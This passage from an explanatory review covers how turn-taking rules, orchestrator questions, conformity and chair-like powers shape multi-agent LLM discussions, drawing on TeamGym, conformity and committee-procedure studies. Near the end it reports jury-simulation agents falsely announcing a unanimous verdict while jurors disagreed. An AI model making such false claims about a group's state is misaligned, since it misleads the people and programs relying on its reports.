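Teamwork alone doesn't explain the second gap either, because a single agent also has trouble with long documents. A single GPT-5.5 agent that read all the documents for the 60 finance problems solved 55% of them, while a GPT-5.5 team that divided the reading solved 77%. But 18 of the single agent's 27 failures were unusable outputs, and excluding those, the two did about equally well.

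### No rule wins everywhere

The main experiment used only one rule, so it doesn't show how the rules compare. Park and colleagues compared all five of their rules in about 50,000 discussions where agents received facts directly and nearly as many where they received documents. In both sets, the differences between rules depended on how the facts were distributed among the agents. On the legal problems, for example, current-speaker selection beat simultaneous responses by 3.9 points when everybody knew one of the facts, but lost by 9.8 points when the team had an extra agent with no fact. These two arrangements also differ in team size, so the cause of the reversal isn't clear.

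A closer comparison on 44 tax-law problems used two Qwen3 models and GPT-5.5. The last two columns show results when the agents had documents as well as an explicit statement of the facts they held.

| Rule | Facts only, one per agent | Facts only, one agent has nearly all | With documents, one per agent | With documents, one agent has nearly all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round-robin | 73.5% | 78.0% | 39.6% | 27.8% |
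| Orchestrator questions one agent at a time | 69.7% | 67.9% | 35.9% | 35.6% |
| Orchestrator asks everyone the same question | 59.8% | 60.9% | 41.2% | 28.0% |
| Current-speaker selection | 75.3% | 78.5% | 46.0% | 37.1% |
| Simultaneous responses | 60.9% | 69.7% | 28.5% | 23.2% |

Current-speaker selection came first in every column, but by less than two points in three of them, and its loss to simultaneous responses on the wider set of legal problems suggests that its lead isn't general. The ranking of the other rules varied. When one agent had nearly all the facts and nobody had documents, round-robin was ten points ahead of the orchestrator that questioned one agent at a time. When Park and colleagues added documents, round-robin was eight points behind.

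In a separate experiment on whether later speakers combine facts correctly or repeat errors, the best turn-taking rule changed when a stronger model made the final decision.

### How narrow questions hide facts

One test used two Qwen3 models and 59 finance problems, and the agents had to find their facts in documents. Round-robin did much better than the orchestrator, especially when one agent held nearly all the facts.

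| How the facts were dealt out | Orchestrator | Round-robin | Round-robin's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per agent | 62.7% | 80.5% | 17.8 points |
| One agent has nearly all | 36.4% | 67.8% | 31.4 points |

When one agent had nearly all the pivotal facts, the agents that held them spoke in 99.2% of cases, so the orchestrator rarely failed to call on the best-informed agent. Park and colleagues suspected that the orchestrator's questions were at fault. Under round-robin, each agent responds to the whole problem, whereas the orchestrator asks something specific, based on a description of the agent that averages about five words. One agent's description was "service proceeds and cybersecurity operations reviewer", but it also had facts about cryptocurrency, earnings and share-based pay. An orchestrator that reads only the description has little reason to ask about those.

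To test this, they replayed the orchestrator's discussions with the same speakers in the same order, but changed the orchestrator's questions. In one version, they added a list of the topics that the agent's facts covered, without the facts themselves, and told the agent to report what it had on each. In another, they replaced the question with "It is your turn to contribute." They ran each version three times, and each time the agents wrote new messages and the orchestrator made a new decision.

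| What the orchestrator asked | Success, one fact per agent | Success, one agent has nearly all | Growth in round-robin's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original question | 65.5% | 37.3% | 15.5 points |
| Original question and list of topics | 69.2% | 50.6% | 5.9 points |
| "It is your turn to contribute." | 71.5% | 64.1% | −5.4 points |
| "It is your turn to contribute." and list of topics | 74.3% | 70.9% | −9.3 points |

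The last column shows how much round-robin's lead over the orchestrator grew when one agent got nearly all the facts. Round-robin's success rate fell by 12.7 points. With the original questions, the orchestrator's fell by 28.2, so the lead grew by 15.5 (13.6 in the first run, before the replay). Each change to the questions reduced this growth significantly, and none of the last three figures in the column is clearly different from zero.

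The replay also helps rule out the possibility that round-robin won because a separate agent made its final decision. The orchestrator still made its own decision in the replay, yet when one agent had nearly all the facts, dropping the specific question brought the orchestrator within four points of round-robin. When each agent had one fact, round-robin was still nine points ahead, so something else may matter in that case.

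One problem about Ball Corporation, a packaging company, shows how a fact gets lost. Part of the task was to calculate how many units of packaging correspond to 1% of customers' emissions, by dividing 106.5 billion units by 40. One agent had the company's number of employees, its staff turnover and the share of emissions, 40%. The orchestrator asked this agent only about employees and turnover, so the agent left out the 40%. The orchestrator then asked the other agent for the number of units and the share of emissions. That agent had only the number of units, but it also gave a share of "approximately 20%", which made the final answer twice what it should have been.

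Specific questions can also help. When three agents each had one fact in the same problem, one told the orchestrator it had no shipment figure, and the orchestrator asked another agent and got the figure. Round-robin failed in this arrangement because the agents gave conflicting numbers of employees and nobody resolved the conflict. Park and colleagues picked these discussions after seeing the results, so the examples only illustrate what can happen.

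A sensible compromise is to have the orchestrator first ask each agent for everything relevant, then ask specific questions about the gaps. The replay doesn't test this directly, because the orchestrator couldn't choose new speakers or follow up on the new messages.

The descriptions also need to be accurate. On 29 problems about civil lawsuits, Park and colleagues shuffled the descriptions so that every agent had another agent's description. The average score for the orchestrator's answers fell from 77.6% to 46.9%, and the share of fully successful answers fell from 24% to zero. Every pivotal fact reached the transcript in all 29 problems when the descriptions were correct, but in only 18 when they were shuffled.

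### When letting everyone speak does harm

The finance results favour asking agents for more, but every agent in those problems held at least one pivotal fact. The tax-law problems show what can happen when most agents have nothing useful to add.

In this experiment, one agent held all but one of the pivotal facts, and a second agent held the remaining one. Between four and ten other agents held none. All the agents responded simultaneously, and then a separate agent read the transcript and gave the answer. When no agent had documents, the teams solved 69.7% of problems. When only the agents without pivotal facts had documents, success fell to 22.5%, even though the two agents with the pivotal facts had the same information as before.

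The documents contained general case facts and tax law, so the uninformed agents now had something to write about. Their messages grew from about 371 tokens per transcript to 1,396, while the two agents that held the pivotal facts still wrote a total of about 204. The informed agents' share of the transcript fell from about a third to an eighth.

Park and colleagues then had the final decision maker answer again using the same messages, with and without those from the uninformed agents.

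| Did the uninformed agents have documents? | All messages | Only messages from the two informed agents |
|---|---|---|
| No | 69.9% | 68.9% |
| Yes | 21.2% | 68.9% |

Removing the messages brought success back to 68.9%, so the facts had been in the transcript and those messages had kept the decision maker from using them properly. The problem affected strong models too. The benefit was larger than that of removing messages from agents that had no documents, by 56 points for GPT-5.5 and 25 points for the smaller Qwen3 model.

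The experiment doesn't show whether the messages did harm because they were long, were distracting or contradicted the pivotal facts. It also tested removing them only with simultaneous responses. Giving documents to the uninformed agents also lowered success by about 30 points under both kinds of orchestrator, but those teams wrote new messages, so the loss may have other causes.

A developer can't simply copy the remedy, because nobody knows in advance which agents hold the key facts. Self-selection would let uninformed agents stay silent, but only if they could tell that they had nothing to add, and models given only a prompt tend to judge this poorly. An orchestrator that has to hear from everyone once could at least avoid calling on the uninformed agents again.

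Limiting the length of messages might also help, if the limit isn't too tight. On 53 legal problems with an orchestrator, GPT-5.5 teams solved 55.3% with a limit of 32 tokens per message and 78.6% with a limit of 128. Raising the limit to 256 brought no further gain. Every agent in this test held a pivotal fact, so the results show how many tokens an agent needs to report one, but not whether a limit would keep uninformed agents from obscuring that fact with their own messages.

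### Training agents to bring in more speakers

Park and colleagues also trained small models on whole discussions. GPT-5.5 scored each final answer, and the reward measured performance only by this score. Training didn't reward an agent for sharing a fact or an orchestrator for calling on everyone. The main runs started from Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from 2024, and one extra finance run started from a Llama 3.1 model of similar size.

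In the first experiment, an orchestrator and the agents it questioned learned together on commercial contracts. In the second, agents worked on finance problems using current-speaker selection, so each speaker chose who spoke next or ended the discussion. A speaker who ended it had to give the answer.

| Problems | Rule | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial contracts (36) | Orchestrator | 12.0% | 22.4% |
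| Merger contracts (26), none used in training | Orchestrator | 5.1% | 5.6% |
| Company filings (39) | Current-speaker selection | 26.0% | 38.8% |
| Annual reports, two or three agents (21) | Current-speaker selection | 54.1% | 67.7% |
| Annual reports, four agents (40), none used in training | Current-speaker selection | 25.5% | 40.8% |

The finance figures after training are averages of three runs. The gains on commercial contracts and company filings are probably somewhat inflated, because Park and colleagues measured them on the same problems they used to choose which version of the trained model to keep.

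Both kinds of team learned to involve more agents. On the commercial contracts, the orchestrator questioned every agent in 100% of problems, up from 81%. In the finance teams, every agent spoke in 87% of the 60 problems from the first two finance sets, up from 62%, and in 83% of the problems with four agents, up from 63%.

In one problem, the agents had to add the sales of two divisions of Mohawk, a flooring company, and halve the total. Before training, an agent halved one division's sales and left out the other. Later, it asked itself for the missing figure and gave itself the next turn. After training, two agents each posted one sales figure, and the third agent used the third message to add them and halve the sum.

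For the finance teams, the improvement seems to have come from the discussions and not from better final decisions. For 40 problems that the teams had completed both before and after training, Park and colleagues had both the untrained and the trained model answer from each transcript. Scores were about seven points higher with the transcripts from after training, whichever model answered. Using the trained model to answer made no clear difference.

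Having more speakers doesn't always bring in more facts. The share of pivotal facts that reached the transcript rose from 38% to 54% on company filings, but stayed at 63% on annual reports with four agents. The trained teams still scored higher on the annual reports, though they also reached a final answer more often, which may account for some of the gain.

Scores can also improve without the orchestrator involving every agent more often. When Park and colleagues trained the other agents first and the orchestrator afterwards, the score on commercial contracts rose to 23.3%, slightly higher than when they trained them all together. This orchestrator questioned every agent in only 67% of problems, less often than before training, and asked much longer questions.

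On merger contracts, the orchestrator that had trained together with its agents kept its new habit of questioning every agent but gained almost nothing from it. It did so in all 26 problems, up from 20 before training. The agents held all 87 pivotal facts, but the orchestrator asked about all or part of only 43. The agents passed on only part of each of 21 facts and none in full. The average score didn't change on the problems that the team answered both before and after training.

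The merger contracts were harder. The agents in a team had about 38,000 words of documents between them, compared with 7,000 for the commercial contracts, and the pivotal passages were more than four times as long. The message limit was 48 tokens in both cases, which leaves little room for a legal clause with its conditions and exceptions. Park and colleagues didn't test a higher limit on the merger contracts, so it isn't clear how much of the failure came from short messages and how much from asking the wrong questions or missing the right passages.

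## How do turn-taking rules spread or stop errors?

Agents that hold different facts have to read one another's messages, but an agent that reads a wrong answer may copy it. A small calculation shows how much copying harms a group.

### Copying and correcting

If three agents independently answer a question with two possible answers, and each is right 70% of the time, their majority vote is right 78.4% of the time. This is the sum of the 34.3% of cases where all three are right (0.7³) and the 44.1% where exactly two are right (3 × 0.7² × 0.3).

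Now suppose the agents speak in turn. The second and third each copy the first with probability one half and otherwise answer independently.

| Agents that copy | How often this happens | Majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 25% | 78.4% |
| One | 50% | 70% |
| Both | 25% | 70% |

If even one later speaker copies the first agent, the two form a majority and settle the vote. The group therefore benefits from having three opinions only when nobody copies. That happens 25% of the time, and the majority is then right 78.4% of the time. In the other 75% of cases it is right 70% of the time, so its overall accuracy is 0.25 × 78.4% + 0.75 × 70% = 72.1%. If both later speakers always copy, the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as the first agent alone.

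Copying doesn't make any agent less accurate. A later speaker that copies half the time is right 85% of the time after a right answer and 35% of the time after a wrong one, so it is still right 70% of the time overall. The group does worse because its agents tend to make mistakes on the same questions.

The calculation leaves out correction. A later speaker may notice a mistake, or the first speaker's reasoning may help it find the right answer. Let *a* be the probability that a later speaker is right after reading a right answer, and *b* the probability that it is right after reading a wrong one. If both later speakers read only the first answer, the majority is right with probability

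0.7 × [1 − (1 − *a*)²] + 0.3 × *b*²

When three agents answer in turn and the majority decides, the group fails after a correct first answer only if both later speakers are wrong, but it needs both to be right after a wrong one. Suppose the first speaker is right 70% of the time, and each later speaker independently has a 95% chance of being right if the first answer was correct and a 60% chance if it was wrong. The majority is then right 80.6% of the time, compared with 78.4% if all three voted independently with 70% accuracy.

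If *b* falls to about 53%, the majority is right 78.4% of the time, the same as with independent votes, even though each later speaker is right about 83% of the time. Reading earlier messages can therefore make individual agents more accurate without improving the majority vote.

### Why the best rule depends on who decides

In TeamGym, where each agent can hold a different fact, a later speaker can also combine what earlier speakers reported. Park and colleagues call such an inference "correct synthesis" when it is sound. The ledger agent in the payroll example does this when it adds George's $5,012 to the $3,000 on the payroll sheet. Error uptake occurs when a later speaker instead uses a false or unsupported claim. The law agent would do this if it read "no tax is due" and concluded that the employer needn't file a return.

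Park and colleagues gave each agent one fact and ran all the agents on one of two Qwen3 models. Round-robin and current-speaker selection did better than simultaneous responses when the same Qwen3 model made the final decision, but simultaneous responses did best when GPT-5.5 made it. The reversal may be small, because they describe it by ranking the rules without giving the margins.

To investigate the causes, the researchers froze the agents' messages and had the final decision maker answer again from edited versions. The 474 transcripts covered 79 problems under the three rules with both Qwen3 models, and GPT-5.5 labelled their syntheses and errors. The two main tests used only the sequential transcripts, 158 for each model.

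In the first test, the decision maker read the facts that agents had reported correctly, either alone or with the correct syntheses from the same transcript. Park and colleagues removed sentences that stated the final answer so the decision maker couldn't copy one. In the second test, it read the original transcript with or without the later sentences that used an earlier error. The error itself stayed in both versions.

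| Agents | Final decision maker | Success with facts alone | Success with facts and syntheses | Gain from adding syntheses | Gain from removing error uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-32B | 54.4% | 69.0% | 14.6 points | 2.5 points |
| Qwen3-32B | GPT-5.5 | 69.6% | 75.3% | 5.7 points | 1.3 points |
| Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B | 60.1% | 77.8% | 17.7 points | 5.7 points |
| Qwen3-235B | GPT-5.5 | 78.5% | 86.7% | 8.2 points | 7.6 points |

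Adding syntheses helped in all four combinations. The gains from removing error uptake were clearly above zero only with the larger model's agents.

With the facts alone, GPT-5.5 did about as well as the Qwen3 decision makers did with both facts and syntheses. It could apparently do much of the combining itself, so it had less to gain from agents that build on one another's messages. But repeated errors still hurt its decisions. When the agents ran on the larger model, removing error uptake helped GPT-5.5 almost as much as adding syntheses did.

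This explains why the sequential rules lost some of their advantage, but not why they fell behind. Syntheses still helped GPT-5.5 more than error uptake hurt it, and Park and colleagues say error uptake doesn't explain the ranking by itself. Perhaps agents report their own facts less fully after reading other messages. The first test couldn't detect this because both versions contained the same facts.

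It probably also overstates how much agents gain from reading one another, because it added only inferences that GPT-5.5 had already marked as correct, and a group of agents working together has no such filter. Some of those inferences also combined a single fact with the list of possible answers, instead of combining facts from two agents.

Park and colleagues also edited the sequential transcripts to remove every sentence that proposed a final answer. Success fell by 5.7 points when Qwen3-32B made the decision and by 10.8 points when Qwen3-235B did. So following another agent's answer helped these decision makers on balance, perhaps because the agents proposing answers had already read several of the facts.

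### How many changes of mind are conformity?

An agent that switches to another agent's answer might have changed its answer without seeing the other one. To separate this from conformity, *Not All Flips Are Conformity* had five GPT-4o agents answer 4,900 MMLU-Pro questions independently, then looked at 1,040 on which they disagreed. Each agent answered these again under three conditions, starting from its original answer each time.

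| What the agent read before answering again | Agents that changed their answer | Individual accuracy on the disputed questions | Majority accuracy on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| (First answers) | – | 36.9% | 76.22% |
| Only its own answer | 37.0% | 42.2% | 77.35% |
| The others' answers | 46.9% | 44.5% | 77.18% |
| The others' answers and reasoning | 50.6% | 45.9% | 77.35% |

When agents reconsidered alone, without seeing anything from the others, they changed more than a third of their answers. A study without this control would have counted many of those changes as social influence. The paper counts a switch as conformity only if the agent kept its answer when it reconsidered alone but adopted another agent's answer when it saw the others' answers. By this definition, agents conformed in 960 of 3,277 cases (29.3%).

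Conformity corrected slightly more errors than it caused. Agents switched from a wrong answer to the right one in 349 of the 960 cases and from the right one to a wrong one in 295. In the other 316, they swapped one wrong answer for another. Another 487 switches happened only when agents could also read the others' reasoning, and slightly more of these went from right to wrong (166) than from wrong to right (146).

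The full exchange made individual agents more accurate than reconsidering alone did, but the majority vote didn't improve. The exchange fixed the group's answer on 107 questions and broke it on another 107, while using 57% more tokens. This can happen when agents become more accurate individually but their remaining errors overlap more, as the calculation above shows.

Correction also needs at least one agent to have the right answer. Among the agents that were wrong and stuck to their answer when alone, 49% had no agent in their group to correct them. In a separate test, the researchers chose the four answers that an agent saw, and one right answer had little effect against three wrong ones. The agent's accuracy was 5.6% when none of the four was right, 14.0% when one was, 61.2% when two were and 89.2% when three were.

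The paper also tested a way to reduce harmful conformity that didn't use the right answers. The method suppressed useful switches along with harmful ones, and accuracy didn't detectably improve. A general instruction to resist the group may have the same problem.

How often agents change their answers when they reconsider alone depends heavily on the model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its answers, and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%. The prompt's wording also affects the rate. On another set of questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when simply asked to answer again and 16.7% when asked to reconsider.

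The study didn't compare turn-taking rules, since all the agents gave their second answers at the same time. They had given their first answers before reading anyone else's view, as in the earlier tests of conformity.

### How quickly opinions converge

Agents can also become more alike over several rounds, and again some of the change happens without any discussion. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (Fadel, Fahs and colleagues, 2026), 25 agents with different personas discussed abortion, climate policy, immigration or elections for ten rounds. The agents ran on one of three small open models. The researchers also ran each group's agents alone, with each agent reading only its own previous message.

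A separate model scored the position in each message from −1 (strongly against) to 1 (strongly for). The variance of these scores measures how widely opinions differ, and the table shows how much it fell by the tenth round.

| What each agent could read | Average fall in variance |
|---|---|
| Only its own messages | 44% |
| About six other agents, mostly its neighbours on a ring | 70% |
| Six or seven other agents, mostly in its own half of the group | 82% |
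| All 24 other agents | 86% |

In 98 of 108 runs, groups ended with less variety than the same agents alone. The difference between reading six neighbours and reading everyone was statistically significant, but it disappeared when Fadel and colleagues used the agents' self-declared positions. They don't claim that the shape of the network matters.

The groups tended to end up more extreme than they began. In 53 runs, every agent that still took a side took the same one. Opinions had started out evenly balanced, so simple averaging would have left them near neutral.

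Most of the convergence happened by the second round, when agents could first read one another. Depending on the network, 62% to 69% of the fall in variance had occurred by then. The prompts may explain part of this early drop, because only the first-round prompts included an instruction to match the strength of wording to the agent's position.

Fadel and colleagues tried three ways of slowing convergence. In the first, agents wrote a private reply before their public one and were prompted to rely on their own view. In the second, the software removed names, merged near-duplicate arguments and brought back arguments from a side that had almost disappeared. It also accepted a change of position only if the agent moved the same way regardless of which side's arguments came first. In the third, agents had to start from a concern specific to their role.

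| Strategy | Average round by which variance had halved | Runs in which it halved within ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8 | 105 of 108 |
| Private reply before the public one | 3.9 | 89 of 108 |
| Balanced arguments | 4.0 | 91 of 108 |
| Reasoning from a role | 3.6 | 84 of 108 |

The averages leave out runs in which variance never halved. Each strategy typically delayed halving by about one round. Balancing the arguments preserved the most variety, and only five of its runs ended with all the remaining opinions on one side. But the model that measured opinions also helped run this strategy and the private-reply one, so their results aren't fully independent of the measure.

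The topics had no right answers, so a fall in variance doesn't show that errors rose, but it does mean that fewer agents are left to challenge a mistake. Fadel and colleagues recommend collecting agents' judgments before the agents read one another's answers, and treating later rounds as arguments instead of votes.

### How discussion narrows ideas

Variety matters even more when a group is looking for new ideas. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 10,000 research proposals written by groups of agents. For each kind of group, they ran 50 separate discussions on each of 20 topics. Each discussion produced one proposal, so the main question was whether separate groups came up with different ideas.

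The Vendi score measures diversity by estimating the effective number of distinct ideas. Fifty identical proposals would score 1, and fifty completely different ones would score 50. Groups of junior researchers scored 8.1, and groups of experts from different fields scored 4.6. DeepSeek-V3, the model behind the agents, rated the experts' proposals slightly higher for quality, at 8.5 out of 10 compared with 7.9 for the junior researchers' proposals.

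Chen and colleagues' figures don't fully support their conclusion that authority suppresses diversity. Groups led by a senior expert scored 6.9, the second-highest result and above the 5.6 for groups without assigned roles. But in the transcripts, agents seem to have rarely challenged the leader. Agents opened a message by deferring to an earlier speaker in about 61% of these discussions, and used phrases of open disagreement in fewer than 1%.

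Increasing the number of agents from three to seven didn't help much either, raising the Vendi score only from about 3.1 to 3.3. But within a single discussion, ideas became slightly more varied over the rounds, even as the group settled on a general direction. A transcript can therefore look lively even when other groups are producing much the same proposal.

The comparison closest to turn-taking varied what agents could read. In one version, agents wrote their ideas before seeing anyone else's. In another, the software put them in new random subgroups each round, where they spoke in turn and saw only their subgroup's messages from that round. Writing first produced the most varied ideas at the start. In the subgroups, ideas became more varied midway through, and agents kept up the most criticism in later turns.

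A model produced this criticism score by rating each message for disagreement or novelty, so the score doesn't show whether the criticism was right. Subgroups also seemed to reduce diversity with o1-mini, an older reasoning model, but that comparison changed the agents' personas too.

Both of these studies varied what agents can read, which is one part of a turn-taking rule. Neither isolated the effect of choosing who speaks next, because Fadel and colleagues had all the agents update at once, and Chen and colleagues changed the agents' roles along with the group's leadership.

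### When should agents see earlier messages?

Earlier messages are most useful when they contain facts that the next speaker lacks and can check. For example, the ledger agent needs to know the $6,000 threshold to see why a payment to George matters. Earlier messages are more dangerous when every agent has the same information and the group will count votes, because an earlier answer may add little evidence but others can still copy it.

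The strength of the final decision maker also matters. A weak one may need the agents to combine the facts first, while a strong one might do better with separate reports, provided each agent can tell which of its facts matter without reading the others' messages.

A developer can measure this trade-off before choosing a rule. The developer could give an agent questions with known answers, show it another agent's right answer to some and a wrong answer to others, and record how often it answers correctly in each case. These two rates are *a* and *b* in the formula above. For three agents that vote, they give a first estimate of whether speaking in turn would beat voting independently. The developer would still need to test the estimate in a full discussion, where the third speaker also reads the second speaker's answer.

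## How much power does the chair of a discussion have?

Committee chairs have long done a job like the orchestrator's. They have four main powers: choosing who speaks, stating the question, setting the order of votes and closing debate. Much of committee procedure exists to limit these powers.

### Rules for recognizing speakers

*Robert's Rules of Order* is a widely used American manual for running meetings. In its 1915 edition, the article *How Business Is Conducted in Deliberative Assemblies* explains who gets the floor when several members want it at once. The chair applies these rules in order:

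1. The member who made the motion goes first, unless they have already spoken on it. Opponents therefore can't define a proposal before its author has explained it.
2. Members who haven't spoken on the question go before those who have. This stops two talkative members from trading turns while others wait, as the personas in FORMS could.
3. If the chair knows which side each member is on, someone who disagrees with the last speaker goes next. A chair therefore can't call a long run of speakers from one side.
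4. Otherwise, the floor goes to whoever stood up first after the last speaker finished. Standing up early, while someone is still talking, doesn't reserve a turn.

Jim Slaughter's *Handling of a Motion*, which summarizes the current twelfth edition, lists the first three rules in the same order. Two members who object to the chair's choice of speaker can appeal to the whole assembly, except in very large meetings.

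*Debate*, another article in the 1915 edition, limits each member to two speeches a day on the same question, each up to ten minutes long, unless a two-thirds vote allows more. Without such a limit, one member could block a decision by refusing to give up the floor.

A motion isn't open to debate until the chair states it, so a chair could block a motion by ignoring it or change it by rewording it. To prevent this, the chair must state the exact motion or rule it out of order. Before taking a vote, the chair has to ask, "Are you ready for the question?" If the chair rushes ahead while a member is trying to get the floor, the vote doesn't count, even if the chair has already announced the result. Ending a debate early takes two-thirds of the votes, so a bare majority can't silence everyone else.

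The chair of a large assembly has to appear impartial. According to the *Frequently Asked Questions* for Robert's Rules of Order, the chair may not make motions or join the debate while presiding, and votes only in a ballot or when one vote would change the result. On a board of up to about a dozen people, the chair can take part like anyone else. A chair often drafts the agenda, but the members have to adopt it and can change it first.

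### Choosing the order of the votes

The order of the votes can decide the result even when every vote is fair. Suppose three members rank three options:

- Member 1: A, B, C
- Member 2: B, C, A
- Member 3: C, A, B

Of three voters, two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. *Order order*, an article in the mathematics magazine Chalkdust, compares such a cycle to rock, paper, scissors. The chair holds a vote between two of the options, then another between the winner and the third.

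| First vote | Winner if members vote for the option they prefer | Winner if members look ahead |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | C | B |
| B against C | A | C |
| A against C | B | A |

If members vote for the option they prefer, A beats B and then loses to C. The chair can make any option win by keeping it out of the first vote.

Members who look ahead will see that the final result will be C if A wins the first vote, and B if B wins it. The first vote is then effectively between C and B, so member 1 votes for B despite preferring A, and B wins. The chair can still get any of the three options but needs a different order.

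Some powers can hurt the chair. Suppose member 1 is the chair and breaks ties, and each member names one option in a single vote. If they all name their favourites, the vote is a three-way tie and the chair picks A. Member 2 likes A least and can predict this, so member 2 names C instead. Member 3 also names C, so C wins, although it is the chair's last choice. Macmillan's *Review Vocabulary*, part of a mathematics textbook, lists this as the "chair's paradox".

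Plott and Levine became interested in agendas partly because their flying club was about to vote on which aircraft to have in its fleet. In *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), they concluded that controlling the agenda can be enough to control a group's decision in some circumstances, but they didn't know how wide that range of circumstances was.

A chair can't influence the decision by reordering votes when there are only two options. In the payroll example, the tax is either due or not, so there would be only one vote.

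### A chair who can respond to each vote

Earlier theorists had found that members who look ahead can limit the power of a chair who has to fix the list of proposals in advance. In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022) studied a chair who chooses each proposal after seeing the previous vote. They proved that under certain conditions, this chair always gets her favourite option, even though the members look ahead and she can't commit to future proposals.

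In each round of their model, the group votes between the chair's proposal and the option that currently stands. The winner stands in the next round, and the option left standing after the last round becomes the decision. In one example, the chair's order of preference is W, X, Y, Z, and the group starts with Z, her least favourite. The three members rank the options as follows:

- Member 1: Z, W, X, Y
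- Member 2: X, Y, Z, W
- Member 3: Y, Z, W, X

In each round, the chair proposes her favorite of the options that a majority prefers to the current one. The table shows the final decision for each starting point.

| Option that stands now | Decision with one round left | With two rounds left | With three rounds left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z | Y | X | W |
| Y | X | W | W |
| X | W | W | W |

With three rounds left, the chair proposes Y. The members can work out that accepting Y will lead to W and that keeping Z will lead to X. Members 1 and 3 prefer W to X, so Y passes, and the chair eventually gets W.

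All three members would rather have kept Z than ended up with W. But they can't rely on one another to keep Z, because if it is still in place in the last round, members 2 and 3 will vote to replace it with Y.

The result has two conditions. First, for every option except the chair's favourite, there must be another that both the chair and a majority prefer. Second, there must be enough rounds. If the list of options is finite and nobody is indifferent between any two of them, one round fewer than the number of options is always enough.

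The first condition holds when a group is dividing money and, in the standard model, almost always when it decides three or more issues at once. It usually fails with one or two issues. For instance, if the group's current choice would beat every other option in a head-to-head vote, the chair can't move the group away from it.

A deadline gives the chair more power. In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (2023), Ali and colleagues point to related models in which the group can reconsider its decision indefinitely and the chair has much less power.

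### The chance to make a proposal

A group can choose a proposer at random instead of letting the chair make every proposal. In Baron and Ferejohn's well-known 1989 model, a legislature divides a sum of money this way. A member's chance of being drawn, called the recognition probability, is a source of bargaining power.

*Recognition probability in legislative bargaining* (Lee and Sethi, 2023) explains a version with three members and two rounds. If the first proposal fails, a new draw picks a proposer for the second round. If the second proposal also fails, nobody gets anything, so the second proposer can keep all the money. Before that draw, a member whose chance of being picked is *p* can therefore expect an average share of *p*.

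The first proposer needs only one other vote. The cheapest way to get it is to offer *p* to whichever of the other two members has the lower probability, and nothing to the third. If all three have the same probability, the proposer keeps two-thirds of the money, one member gets a third and the other gets nothing.

With unequal probabilities, a better chance of proposing can backfire, because it makes a member's vote more expensive.

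| Member | Recognition probability | Expected share in theory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 24.8% |
| 2 | 33% | 33.0% |
| 3 | 31% | 42.2% |

Lee and Sethi tested this with 198 students in four versions of the game. In three of them, students with a higher recognition probability earned more, contrary to the theory. Proposers often chose the member with the higher probability as a partner, even though that member's vote should have cost more. In all four versions, the vast majority of students paid for a better chance of getting the highest probability.

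Letting members amend a proposal is one possible check on the proposer. Britz and Gersbach (2026) reanalysed this arrangement in *Open Rule Legislative Bargaining* and found that it tends to produce longer delays and less equal shares than Baron and Ferejohn had predicted.

The model fits groups of AI agents best when the agents want different things and each proposal goes straight to a vote. In an ordinary discussion, having the floor gives an agent much less power, because the next speaker can argue for something else.

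### What an orchestrator controls

An orchestrator can hold all of the chair's powers at once, usually without the limits that committees place on them.

| Power | Chair under Robert's Rules | Orchestrator |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing speakers | Follows an order of preference, and members can appeal | Can choose any agent, usually with no appeal |
| Stating the question | States the exact motion that a member made | Can write its own questions |
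| Ordering the votes | Members adopt the agenda and can change it | Can choose which options the group compares, or decide without a vote |
| Closing debate | Needs two-thirds of the votes to end it early | Can stop whenever it judges that the group has finished |
| Taking part | Stays out of the debate in large meetings | Can write the final answer |

The power to write questions is easy to overlook, but in TeamGym, narrow questions led agents to leave out facts that the group needed.

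Some orchestrators can also create new agents, which is like a chair appointing extra members during a meeting. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) reports that one commercial system, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, can coordinate up to 300 agents.

A developer could copy many of the committee's protections. Limiting message length and calling first on agents that haven't spoken require no extra model calls. Alternating between sides requires extra calls unless the program already knows each agent's current answer.

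Before ending a discussion, the program could also ask every agent whether it has anything to add, which takes one call per agent. In the payroll example, this would give the ledger agent a chance to mention George if the orchestrator tried to stop after the payroll agent's message.

### A jury with a guaranteed dissenter

The simulated jury in *12 Angry AI Agents* had one of these protections, because its selector made sure the lone dissenter got turns. In the film that inspired the simulation, this juror gradually persuades the other eleven to acquit.

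The agents ran on either GPT-4o or Llama 4 Scout. In the standard version, eleven of them had a starting vote of guilty in their instructions. A second version removed the starting votes, and a third included an instruction to change position if a counterargument was sound. Each figure in the table is an average of three runs.

| Version | Vote changes per run, GPT-4o | Vote changes per run, Llama 4 Scout |
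|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| No starting votes | 0.7 | 3.3 |
| Told to be open-minded | 1.0 | 6.0 |

Seventeen of the 18 runs ended in a hung jury. In the other, Llama agents without starting votes acquitted the defendant. Only six votes changed in that run, so at least half of the jurors presumably favoured acquittal at the first count.

The dissenter argued for reasonable doubt in every run but almost never won over the others. Guaranteed turns weren't enough, but the experiment can't show whether they helped, because every run used the same kind of selector, with no round-robin for comparison. Both models are now old, and the personas may have made the jurors stubborn, since one persona was "absolutely certain" of the defendant's guilt.

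The stopping rule was the same in every run too. Discussions could last 150 turns, but they ended after 36 to 84, usually because three votes in a row had shown no change. The paper treats this as proof of a real deadlock, but none of the stopped juries continued deliberating to test this. If there were a 30% chance that at least one juror changed sides between votes, the rule would stop 34% of juries at the first opportunity (0.7³), even though opinions were still moving slowly.

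Agents, especially those running on Llama, sometimes announced a unanimous verdict while the jurors still disagreed. The foreman often led these announcements, and some messages ended with "THE END." The program counted the votes itself, so the false claims didn't settle the verdict. A stopping rule that searched messages for the word "unanimous" could have accepted them.

### Deciding when to stop

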